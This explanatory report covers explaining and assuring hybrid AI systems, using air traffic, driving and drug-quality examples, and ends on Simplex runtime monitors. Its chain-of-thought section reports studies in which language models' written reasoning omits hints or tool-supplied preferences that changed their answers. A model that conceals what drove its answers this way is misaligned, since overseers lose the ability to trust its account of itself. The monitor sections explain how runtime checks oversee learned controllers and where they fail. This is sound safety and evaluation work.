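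*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to put a range around each new prediction. Suppose the developer sorts the network's errors on 99 encounters not used in training, from smallest to largest. For a range that should contain the actual distance 90% of the time, the developer takes the 90th error. If that error is 1.3 miles, a prediction of 4.2 miles gets a range from 2.9 to 5.5 miles. In general, with *n* encounters and a target rate *r*, the developer takes the error in position (*n* + 1) × *r*, rounded up. A diagnostic model would give a set of answers instead of a range, such as "pneumonia or heart failure".

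The method works because, if the new encounter comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 by size, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true even for a bad network, though its ranges would be too wide to be useful.

The 90% figure is an average. If one aircraft in ten is climbing, the ranges could contain the actual distance for 95% of cruising aircraft but only 45% of climbing ones. The 90% figure also stops holding if conditions change, for example after an airline buys new aircraft. The air traffic system also has the problem that arose with EXP-06, because the 99 encounters would mostly be ones the controller left alone, and these may differ from the encounters that cause alerts.

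### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model generates this text in the same way as any other text, and it may leave out whatever determined the answer, even though it reads like a trace.

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

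Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the hint's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites lower figures from a study by Chen and colleagues, 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the hint was a model's own earlier answer, the models mentioned it in only 35.5% of cases. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

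These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. Searching for fixed phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that the search missed raised the rate to 82.6%. A single language model, deciding whether the hint was a reason for the answer and not just a passing mention, gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method and seventh under the single judge. A developer who quotes a faithfulness rate to a regulator should therefore say how it was judged, and a regulator can't compare rates from developers who used different methods.

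The operator may see even less than the judges did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares a model's reasoning with the final answer that a user normally reads. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. It appeared in both in 32.4% of cases.

Outsiders often can't read the full reasoning of the newest commercial models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a blog post on tests of 30 models, notes that the GPT and Gemini models and the latest Claude models it covers provide only a summary. In the reasoning or summaries available, all 30 models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones. This is safer than the reverse, because following a wrong hint does more harm. But the GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely disclosed them.

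In a hybrid system, much of what a language model reads comes from other programs rather than the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted clues to a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to follow the preference when the clue came from a tool. They were also less likely to record it when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when they read a summary of it. In every model, answers that followed the preference without a record of the decision were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the clue came from a tool.

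Telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source did not reliably close the gap between tools and user messages. The gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unrecorded influence from the user's message increased. Political preferences are a very different subject from aircraft maintenance, but a maintenance assistant that retrieves an email about a manager's dislike of delays might also follow it without recording its influence.

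Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They replaced the reasoning with three dots in cases that had failed the hint test. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to them. They also let models try repeatedly. Given the professor's hint and 16 attempts, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once. Two others stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with hints in metadata or visual markers.

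A missing hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. But an operator sees only one attempt, and if the omitted factor decided the answer, an incomplete account can mislead as badly as a false one. It is safer to treat written reasoning as an argument for the answer than as a record of how the model produced it. If the operator can check each step, as in Fok and Weld's maze, the reasoning can support the answer even if the model reached it some other way.

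A developer can also have the language model translate the question into code or logical statements, which another program then solves. Young points out in *Lie to Me* that this makes the reasoning faithful by construction but works only for questions that can be translated. The learned part still does the translation, and the symbolic part does only the steps after it.

### What a trace contains

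In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues argue that critical systems should reason with explicit knowledge and use machine learning only for tasks that need no explanation. In their demonstration, two simulated robots search a flat for lost keys, and panels on the screen show how each robot interpreted the request, what it planned and why. The panels leave out the learned parts, such as those that drive the robots' movements. Few users will care how a robot turns its wheels, but in the air traffic example the learned part supplies the distances on which the alert depends, so an explanation without it would omit the most doubtful step.

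Suppose that the air traffic system has a second rule, under which an aircraft in an emergency keeps its course and the other one turns. Its trace might be:

1. The predicted horizontal distance is 4.2 miles (network).
2. The predicted vertical distance is 600 feet (network).
3. Aircraft A and B are in conflict (distance rule, from 1 and 2).
4. Aircraft B has declared an emergency (controller's entry).
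5. Aircraft A has to turn (emergency rule, from 3 and 4).

The trace shows that the conclusion follows from these facts and rules. An engineer can test whether the trace is faithful by giving the engine only the listed facts and rules, which should produce the same conclusion. Removing line 4 should make line 5 disappear. If it doesn't, the engine used something that the trace omits.

A trace can easily leave out that a conclusion depended on a missing fact. If a rule allows a right turn unless the airspace on that side is closed, an engine that works under the closed-world assumption permits the turn because it found no closure on record. The trace should include "no closure recorded" on its own line so that a controller who knows of a closure can see the mistake.

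### Why no answer exists

Sometimes the solver finds no acceptable turn. A list of every constraint would be a poor explanation, because most of them may have nothing to do with the problem. A *minimal conflict* is a set of constraints that can't all hold together, but would leave a solution if any one of them were dropped. Suppose that a right turn by aircraft A has to meet four constraints:

- At least 20 degrees, to pass 5 miles from aircraft B.
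- At most 15 degrees, to stay out of closed airspace.
- At most 30 degrees, to avoid a third aircraft.
- At most 45 degrees, under local operating rules.

The solver can find the minimal conflict by leaving out one constraint at a time. It discards the 45-degree and 30-degree limits because there is still no solution without them. It keeps the other two constraints because a turn of 20 degrees works without the 15-degree limit, and a turn of 10 degrees works without the 20-degree minimum. The explanation is that a right turn can't both keep aircraft A 5 miles from aircraft B and avoid the closed airspace. The controller can't reopen the airspace, so they might try a change of altitude.

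A problem can have several minimal conflicts. If the third aircraft limited the turn to 18 degrees instead of 30, that limit would also conflict with the 20-degree minimum. A controller who saw only the conflict with the closed airspace might get permission to cross it and then find that there was still no solution.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) uses minimal conflicts, called "irreducible infeasible sets", to explain why a planning problem has no solution. "Hybrid" here means combining continuous and discrete behaviour, as in control engineering.

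### Why this plan and not that one

When a solver does find a plan, operators often want to know why it differs from the one they had in mind. Sarwar's method adds the operator's alternative as a constraint, plans again and compares the results. Suppose the controller asks why aircraft A should turn right rather than left. The solver, now restricted to left turns, might find that the smallest safe one is 35 degrees and adds 9 miles to the flight, compared with 3 miles for the right turn. The method handles other questions in the same way, such as why an action comes before a certain time or why the plan includes it.

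The answer depends on the quality of the comparison. If the solver doesn't always find the best plan, a shorter left turn may exist. And if the system compares only distance flown, it will miss the controller's reason for preferring left, perhaps a storm on the right.

If the system finds no left turn, the display should read "none found" rather than "none possible". Sarwar points out that no method can settle every mixed continuous and discrete planning problem, so a planner's failure doesn't prove that no plan exists. Sarwar's framework can prove that there is no plan, but only within a limit on how far ahead the analysis looks.

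### Certificates

When a solver's answer is a turn of 20 degrees, the turn serves as the certificate. A small program can calculate the new tracks and confirm that each constraint holds, without information about how the solver found the turn.

The claim that no turn exists needs a proof. In the example, the turn has to be at least 20 degrees and at most 15, which would require 20 to be no greater than 15. Larger problems may have thousands of constraints and variables. If the constraints are linear inequalities, the certificate can be a list of multipliers, one for each constraint. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results. If the variables cancel and leave a false statement, such as 20 ≤ 15, the constraints have no solution. The checker only multiplies and adds, so an engineer can review all of it, while the solver may be far too complex for that. Some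 solvers for logical problems record their inferences so that a separate program can check them one by one.

Certificates can also show whether a smaller turn would have been enough, which the controller can't tell from the radar display. If the certificate is a proof that no turn below 20 degrees meets the constraints, a program can check it.

### How transparent the symbolic part is

The traces so far are short, but real ones may be long. A sector with 40 aircraft has 780 pairs. The system can explain a conflict by showing only the two aircraft involved, but to explain that there are no conflicts, it has to cover all 780 pairs. At three lines per pair, that trace would have 2,340 lines, and even a faithful trace of that length might go unread. In the maze experiments, people accepted more wrong answers with written directions than with a drawn path, and those directions were far shorter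 than this trace. In an extreme case from mathematics, a 2016 computer proof of a problem about Pythagorean triples took up about 200 terabytes.

A program can check every line of a proof while the controller reads a short summary, such as "780 pairs checked, closest predicted distance 5.3 miles". The controller then has to trust the checker instead of following the reasoning, but a small checker is much easier to assess than the full system. Even a minimal conflict, which contains no unnecessary constraints, may have 50 of them, and finding the smallest minimal conflict can take much longer than finding any one. If there are several, someone has to choose which to show.

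A trace can also rest on a wrong or incomplete rule. A light aircraft behind a heavy one may need more than 5 miles of separation because of wake turbulence. If nobody wrote a rule for this, the system will find no conflict at 5.3 miles, and every line of its trace will be correct. Proof checking can't find the omission because it tests only whether the conclusion follows from the existing rules. A short explanation gives an experienced controller a better chance of noticing it, but people find it harder to spot a missing rule than a wrong one.

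Finally, the solver may be faulty. Suppose aircraft A is on a heading of 350 degrees. A right turn of 20 degrees takes it past north to a heading of 10. A program with a bug might subtract 350 from 10, get −340, and reject the manoeuvre as a 340-degree left turn. It would then report that no right turn exists, and its trace would repeat the error because the same program produces both.

An independent checker would catch this mistake if the solver made it while searching with the right constraints, because the proof would contain a false step. But if the mistake is in the code that turns headings into constraints, the solver and the checker both receive the wrong problem, and the proof will pass. Certificates therefore remove the need to trust the solver, but the rules, the facts and their translation into constraints still have to be trusted. The checker also treats an estimate, such as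 the network's 4.2 miles, as an ordinary fact.

### The two parts compared

| Question | Learned part | Symbolic part |
|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | Each feature's share, relative to an average prediction. A language model's written reasoning may omit what decided the answer. | The facts and rules in the trace, or the minimal conflict if there is no solution |
| What would change it? | A counterfactual input, which an engineer can confirm by rerunning the model | A different fact or rule, or an alternative plan for comparison |
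| How sure is it? | Calibrated confidence or a conformal range, valid on average for cases like those in the test data | The conclusion is certain if the facts and rules are right, but the trace gives no probability that they are |
| Who can check it? | Engineers with access to the model and to past results | Operators, if the trace is short, or a small independent program, if there is a certificate |
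| What remains unchecked? | Whether this particular prediction is right, and how the model behaves in unfamiliar conditions | Whether the facts are true, the rules are correct and complete, and the constraints describe the real situation |

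## Errors where the learned part feeds the symbolic part

A correct trace can rest on a false fact from the learned part, such as a prediction that two aircraft will pass 4.2 miles apart when they will pass 7 miles apart. The symbolic part can detect a false fact if it contradicts another one. Suppose a network labels a radar track at 35,000 feet "helicopter" and the knowledge base states that helicopters don't fly that high. The engine can report that the label and the altitude can't both be right, but not which is wrong. Most false facts, however, don't contradict anything else in the system. The predicted distance of 4.2 miles, for example, is as plausible as 7.

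### Right answers from wrong concepts

The most troublesome systematic errors are reasoning shortcuts, which are learned groundings that are wrong but still yield correct answers in training. They arise because developers often train the network and the rules together and label only the final answer, so the network has to learn the concepts from the answers alone. Labeling the concepts takes more work, because someone has to mark everything in a dashcam image that could matter instead of just marking the image "stop" or "go".

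*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified driving case. A network reports whether an image contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light, and a rule stops the car if either is present. A network that confuses the two still stops the car every time it should, because the rule treats them alike. More data doesn't help, even if the training images include every combination of pedestrians and lights.

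When the network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, the car still stops, but the trace gives the wrong reason. The action goes wrong only when the rules change. Suppose the developers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if nobody is on the road. A pedestrian steps out, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, and under the rule, the ambulance drives on.

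A shortcut can also do harm without any change of rules. For example, developers might build an air traffic network that gives two yes-or-no answers, "too close horizontally" and "too close vertically", but train it only on whether there was a conflict. A conflict needs both answers to be yes, so a network that swapped them would still give correct alerts. But if two aircraft were at the same altitude and 20 miles apart, the display would show them as separated by altitude. A controller who relied on this might turn one towards the other.

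The network in the original example avoids this error if its developers trained it on measured distances. A regulator can therefore learn a lot by asking whether the developers trained each concept on its own labels or only through the final answer.

### Counting the possible shortcuts

The definition can be made exact. Let *g* be the true concepts in an input and α(*g*) the concepts that the network reports. Let β be the rule that turns concepts into an answer. The network has taken a reasoning shortcut if

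β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data, but α(*g*) ≠ *g* for at least one possible *g*.

This version assumes that the network always outputs the same concepts for the same *g*. The number of shortcuts is then the number of functions α, other than the correct one, that meet the first condition.

In the driving case, *g* has four possible values: neither a pedestrian nor a red light, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. The first means "go", so the network has to report it correctly. The other three all mean "stop", so the network can report any of those three for each one, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 functions. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues note that, in general, if *M* combinations of concepts can produce the same answer, that answer multiplies the count by *M* to the power *M*.

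Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, work through a case with four digits. A network reads images of the digits 0 to 3 without being told which is which. Training supplies only two facts: the 0 and the 3 add up to 3, and so do the 1 and the 2. The network must use each digit once. It can read the 0 as any of the four digits, which settles its reading of the 3, and can then read the 1 as either of the two digits left. This makes eight possible readings, including these four:

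| Reading of the images 0, 1, 2, 3 | Sum for 0 and 3 | Sum for 1 and 2 | Digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 of 4 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 3, 1, 2, 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 1, 0, 3, 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 of 4 |

All seven shortcuts score 100% on the sums, but two of them get only half the digits right and the other five, including the four not shown, get none right.

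### Symmetries in the constraints

Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts like these to symmetries, changes to the readings that leave every constraint satisfied. In the digit case, the two sums share no digits, so swapping the readings within one sum does not affect the other.

Linking all the concepts doesn't always remove the symmetry. Suppose the only rule about a traffic light is that green leads to amber, amber to red, and red back to green. Swapping two colours breaks the rule, but shifting all three by one step doesn't, so a network could classify every green light as amber, every amber as red and every red as green. One labelled example would rule this out.

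Developers can look for shortcuts before training. A program searches for a reading that differs from the intended one but also satisfies the constraints. No known method does this quickly in every case, but on eight benchmark tasks each search by Takemura and colleagues took about half a second or less. In two of the four digit tasks, no shortcut remained when each concept had to be used exactly once. In the two driving tasks, which have 21 concepts each, the search reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. The full training data might rule out many of these, because the search used only two to eight invented samples for each non-digit task.

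If the search finds no shortcut, adding more constraints can't create one. Any shortcuts it does find could make training go wrong, but won't necessarily. The search covers only the rules, so developers still have to test what the trained network learned.

### What trained models learn

Testing only the final answers can't reveal a shortcut, so the test data need labelled concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ran such tests on several well-known methods for combining neural networks with rules. In one task, the models were trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sums. DeepProbLog, which combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, identified only 8% of the digits correctly. Logic Tensor Networks, which turn rules into degrees of truth, identified 13%. Random guessing would get about 10%, and a model can do worse than that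 if it consistently misreads digits.

In a second task, which used coloured shapes, the models identified 35% to 39% of the concepts. Correcting the concepts there also greatly improved the final answers, so ordinary errors may account for part of this result.

The driving results matter more for safety. The driving test used real dashcam images and scored the concepts with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses concepts or reports ones that aren't there. DeepProbLog scored 0.08, so an explanation that cited its concepts as the reasons for an action would have been almost worthless.

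### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the four-digit case, labelling the 1 leaves two possible readings, and labelling the 0 as well leaves only the correct one. (The paper's introduction gives four readings after the first label, but the full working in its appendix leaves two.) Takemura and colleagues prove that with *k* shortcuts and *r* possible labels, identifying the correct reading for certain takes at least log*ᵣ*(*k* + 1) labels. Here that is log₄ 8 = 1.5, so the minimum is two labels.

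Two labels are enough only if the network reads every image of a digit in the same way. Handwriting varies, so a real network needs more labels. The number of concepts to label also grows with the task. In one driving task, the researchers' repair method removed all the shortcuts only after fixing the meaning of all 21 concepts. The method failed on two of the eight tasks, which is puzzling because it fixes a new concept at each step and should succeed by the time it has fixed them all.

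*Prototypes* need fewer labels. The network turns each image into a point in an abstract space, and a concept's prototype is the average of its labelled points. A new image gets the concept with the closest prototype. Each concept's probability is proportional to exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance from the image to that concept's prototype. If the only candidates are "4" and "9", and the image's squared distances from their prototypes are 1 and 3, the probability of "4" is about 88%.

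Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared prototypes with other remedies on the digit task. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts. Semantic Loss penalises a network during training when its outputs break the rules.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Labels on every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| The same labels and two extra training terms | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
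| Prototypes, with one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

One of the extra terms rewards the use of a variety of concepts, and the other requires the model to reconstruct the image. Labelling two digits thoroughly helped much less than labelling one image of each digit and using prototypes. But the prototypes need an example of nearly every concept. On the coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

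Prototypes helped much less with dashcam images. The researchers labelled 126 images for 21 concepts, which meant 2,646 yes-or-no decisions, but the score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. Results varied so much between runs that even this gain is uncertain. The theory behind the method assumes that images of the same concept lie close together in the abstract space. This is easier to achieve with digits than with pedestrians, who may be distant, half hidden or in the dark.

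Training on several tasks can also remove shortcuts. If the network in the four-digit case also learned that the 0 and the 1 add up to 1, two readings would remain, and a further sum, 0 + 2 = 2, would leave only the correct one. For the car, developers could also train the network under the ambulance rule, which treats pedestrians and red lights differently. Suitable data can be hard to find, because the extra task has to separate the concepts that the first one confuses. Recordings of ambulances passing red lights, for example, are much rarer than recordings of ordinary traffic.

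Changing the network's design may reduce the number of shortcuts without requiring extra resources. Marconato and colleagues consider a task in which a network reads two binary digits and the answer is whether they differ. If the network reads both digits together, there are 15 shortcuts. If it applies the same reading function to each digit separately, only one is left, which reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Separate reading is harder to arrange for pedestrians and traffic lights because they appear in the same image.

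A developer can also leave the shortcut in place and make the system report it. Several networks, trained to favour different interpretations of the input, will give the same answer but identify different concepts where the rules don't settle which is right. In the driving case, they would all stop the car, but some would report a pedestrian and others a red light. The display could then show "stop" as certain and the reason as unknown. This multiplies the training work and doesn't supply the right concept, but it shows the developer which concepts to label.

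### Passing uncertainty through a rule

Even a network with the right concepts is rarely certain of them. Probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog handle this by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts that lead to an answer. Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, independently of each other. The probability of "stop" is

(0.9 × 0.2) + (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.92.

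The three terms stand for a red light and a pedestrian together, a red light alone, and a pedestrian alone. With 21 yes-or-no concepts there are over two million combinations, so programs first convert the rules into a more compact form, which often makes the sum manageable.

In the air traffic example, the 71% chance of a conflict came from multiplying two probabilities of about 0.84, assuming the errors were independent. The bare trace contains only "conflict", as it would if the probability were 0.99.

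The errors may well be related. If an aircraft starts its climb later than the network expects, both its altitude and its position will differ from the prediction. If the errors tend to make both distances too small or both too large, the two conditions are more likely to hold together. With normally distributed errors, the probability of a conflict rises to about 0.75 for a correlation of 0.5 and falls to about 0.69 for a correlation of −0.5.

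An engineer who knows nothing about the correlation can still bound the probability that both conditions hold. It is at most 0.84, the probability of each condition alone, and at least 0.84 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.68. The display could show "conflict, 68% to 84% likely". To narrow the range, the engineer can take the pairs of errors from past encounters, add each pair to the present prediction, and count how often both distances fall below their limits. This preserves the correlation because both errors in a pair come from the same encounter.

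Correlation between errors matters much more when a conclusion depends on many facts. Suppose the system reports no conflict among the 780 pairs of aircraft in a busy sector, and each pair has a 0.1% chance of being a conflict that the system missed. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole report is correct is 0.999⁷⁸⁰, or about 46%. If a single cause, such as a faulty wind forecast, made all the errors occur together, the probability would be 99.9%. An engineer who made the wrong assumption about correlation could therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the report's reliability.

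Assuming independence also makes it harder for a model's probabilities to reveal a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues cite a proof of this kind by van Krieken and colleagues, and the driving case shows why. If the only information is that the car must stop, the model should give a probability of 1 to there being a pedestrian or a red light, but less than 1 to each. If it treats the two as independent and gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability of stopping is only 0.75. That probability reaches 1 only if the model gives at least one of the two a probability of 1, and nothing in the training data determines which. Training therefore rewards unjustified confidence about why the car must stop.

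### When a language model writes the logic

A language model that translates written requirements into logic can also introduce false premises by reversing a conditional. For example, "A case may be closed only if the quality manager has approved it" means that if a case is closed, the manager has approved it. A model might instead write that if the manager has approved a case, it is closed.

If someone closes a case without approval, this breaks the requirement but satisfies the reversed version, which applies only to approved cases. The solver proves that the case complies, and an independent checker confirms the proof, because both received the reversed version.

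A solver rejects a formula with a missing bracket but accepts a well-formed one that misstates the requirement, so the share of translations that run without an error is a poor measure of accuracy. A better test is for people who know the requirements but didn't build the translator to compare each formula's meaning with the original. Even a low error rate can be serious in a long document. If a model has a 98% chance of translating each requirement correctly, and errors are independent, the chance that it translates all 50 requirements in a document correctly is about 36%.

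Rombach and colleagues propose to build on such translations in regulated industries, but they consider reliable translation an open research problem. Regulations leave some conditions unstated and use terms whose meaning depends on context, and several sets of rules can apply to the same case. Rombach and colleagues suggest that language models draft the formulas and symbolic methods check whether these are consistent, complete and faithful to the regulation. Consistency is the easiest to check, because a solver can find formulas that contradict each other. Faithfulness is harder because the regulator's intention exists only in ordinary language, so a solver has no formal statement of it to compare the formulas with.

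People can check faithfulness more easily if they see cases instead of formulas. A solver could list situations the translated rule allows, such as "closed, not approved", and a quality manager would notice the mistake at once. Two models could also translate the requirement separately, and a solver could then search for a situation in which the results differ. This misses any mistake both models make.

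These checks are practical when a company translates a rule once and uses it for years, but much less so when a language model translates an operator's question during work, because the operator needs the answer before anyone can review the formula. An ordinary program could at least turn the formula back into a plain-language sentence with fixed wording, so the operator sees which question the solver answered. If the language model wrote that sentence, it might repeat the original question, and the operator would not see the error.

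### Explaining the parts together

Separate explanations of a network and a rule can both be correct and still mislead. Suppose a small course change by one aircraft raised the network's predicted distance from 3.0 miles to 4.2. An explanation of the network would rank the course change as a major influence. But both distances are below the rule's 5-mile threshold, so the change had no effect on the alert. Only an explanation that covers both the network and the rule can show this.

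Nolle, Stahl and El-Mihoub argued in *On Explanations for Hybrid Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that hybrid systems need an overall explanation derived from explanations of their parts. They count any combination of two or more AI subsystems as hybrid, including two networks. They describe earlier attempts, including a driving system that used saliency maps to explain its classifications and a river flow model to which researchers applied two general explanation tools. They thought these explained both systems only partly.

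How to combine the explanations depends on how the subsystems are arranged. If they work one after another, each passes its explanation to an "explanation mixer", which produces the overall explanation. If they work in parallel, a second mixer combines their answers. Nolle and colleagues leave open what to do when one subsystem runs inside another, which is a difficult case. For example, if a solver used a network to estimate how much fuel each of 200 possible turns would use, the network would produce 200 explanations, most of them for turns that the solver rejected.

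They propose connecting the parts with a *blackboard system*. Each subsystem reads data from a shared store and writes its results and explanations there, and a generator designed for the application combines them into one explanation for the user. This last step is the hardest, and they don't specify how it should work. The generator would need to handle contradictions, because two explanation tools can give conflicting accounts of the same model, as Nolle and colleagues note. A single smooth account could hide these conflicts, as well as large differences in how well its statements are supported.

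### An audit explanation for drug manufacturing

Rombach and colleagues' proposal for quality management in the pharmaceutical industry separates the better-supported statements from the rest. When a company finds a problem such as contaminated raw material, it opens a case, classifies the severity, looks for the cause, and plans and approves a correction. The person who investigates may not also approve the correction.

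In the proposed design, a formal model of the process determines which step comes next, and a language model makes the judgement within the step. To classify severity, the language model receives a description of the problem, the relevant procedures and figures on past cases, and must answer "minor", "major" or "critical". A layer between the two parts checks that the answer is one of these three and that "critical" leads to a notification of the authorities. If the check fails, the system prompts the language model again and includes the constraint that the answer broke.

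An auditor who later reviews the case would receive an explanation in three parts, each marked to show how far it can be relied on:

| Auditor's question | Source of the answer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this step happen at this point? | Trace of the process model | Guaranteed by the design |
| What evidence did the language model use, and how did it reach its judgement? | Its written reasoning and the evidence it cited | Best effort, and possibly unfaithful |
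| Did the answer meet the formal constraints? | Validation record of the layer between the parts | Guaranteed for the constraints checked |

Suppose the language model wrongly classifies a dangerous contamination as minor. The process trace is correct because the classification happened at the right time, and the validation record is correct because "minor" is an allowed answer and doesn't require a notification. Only the evidence could reveal the mistake, and the model's account of how it used that evidence is the least reliable part of the explanation. The marks would therefore direct the auditor to the laboratory report rather than the process log.

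"Guaranteed" in the last row means that the system checked the answer against the written constraints, but a hurried auditor might think it means the classification was right. A label such as "format and notification rule checked, severity not checked" would be safer.

The design would send a classification to a person if the language model's confidence was too low. This catches low-confidence errors, but not errors made with high confidence.

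Rombach and colleagues present all this as a research agenda and say its practical feasibility has yet to be shown. The approach also depends on up-to-date formal process models, which drug manufacturers usually have but many other organisations don't. A first trial could give auditors a set of closed cases, some with a wrong severity, and compare how many errors they find with and without the marks.

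## Runtime monitors and fallback controls

In Rombach and colleagues' design, the language model tries again when a check fails. A drug manufacturer can wait for a second answer, but a system that controls something in motion, such as a car approaching a wall, needs another way to act when it rejects a learned model's proposal. The usual solution is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first used to test new, complex controllers on dangerous equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

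### How the fallback takes over

Simplex has three components. The learned controller usually performs best but comes with no guarantee of safety. The *fallback controller* is simpler, and engineers have verified it. A runtime monitor decides which of the two is in control. The system repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the current state, such as the car's speed and its distance from the wall.
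2. The learned controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor predicts the state that would follow.
4. If the fallback controller could still keep the car safe from that state, the monitor allows the action.
5. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

The fourth step is stricter than checking that the action won't cause an immediate accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no safety rule, and the *safe set* contains only those from which the system can continue to obey the rules. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time.

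A car approaching a wall at speed *v* and braking at a rate *a* needs a distance *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, this is 25 metres. The monitor has to intervene slightly earlier because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 25.8 metres to stop, so the fallback controller has to take over about 27.8 metres from the wall. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same technique in general terms, as shrinking the safe region by a margin based on the time step and how fast the state can change.

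In traffic, a simple formula can rarely determine when a monitor should switch to the fallback controller. The monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates every position the vehicle could reach, and switches if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach. Alternatively, a monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre and check that it ends in a safe state. For a car, this could be a standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it might circle clear of terrain instead. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better in changing surroundings than a set of safe states calculated in advance, but that its predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

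The fallback controller doesn't always need to be proved safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace that advance proof. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, and the architecture prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

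### What the regulator has to establish

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes Simplex as separating "capability" from "authority". The learned controller may be the most capable part of the system, but it has authority only while the monitor allows it. A regulator may never find out why a network issued a command to accelerate towards a wall. For approval, it matters more whether the monitor would detect the command and whether the fallback controller would then stop the car.

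This makes the regulator's task easier in some ways. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor doesn't become harder to verify as the learned controller grows more complex, and doesn't need verifying again when the controller changes. They still want some confidence in the controller itself, even with a monitor in place.

The guarantee also depends on the monitor's model of the world. If ice reduces the car's maximum deceleration from 8 metres per second squared to 3, the stopping distance at 20 metres per second rises from 25 metres to 67. A monitor that still assumes a dry road would intervene far too late and would record every check as passed.

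### Monitoring inputs, outputs and confidence

The monitor in the car example checks proposed actions. Many learned parts, such as a network that finds the runway in a camera image, only perceive things, so there is no action to check. A monitor for such a part has to look for signs that the output may be wrong.

An input monitor checks whether the conditions are within the operational design domain, or whether the image resembles the training data. An output monitor checks whether the answer is plausible. If the detected runway jumps from one side of the image to the other between two frames, for example, at least one answer is wrong. A confidence monitor rejects the network's low-confidence answers. Some monitors also compare the network's internal signals with those it produced during correct predictions.

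*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways. One rejected images taken from outside a specified approach path. Another rejected images with unusual properties, such as extreme brightness. The third checked the network's internal signals. The first three columns below give the paper's results, and the last is calculated from them.

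| Monitor | Images with an undetected error | Images rejected although the network was right | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach path | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal signals | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
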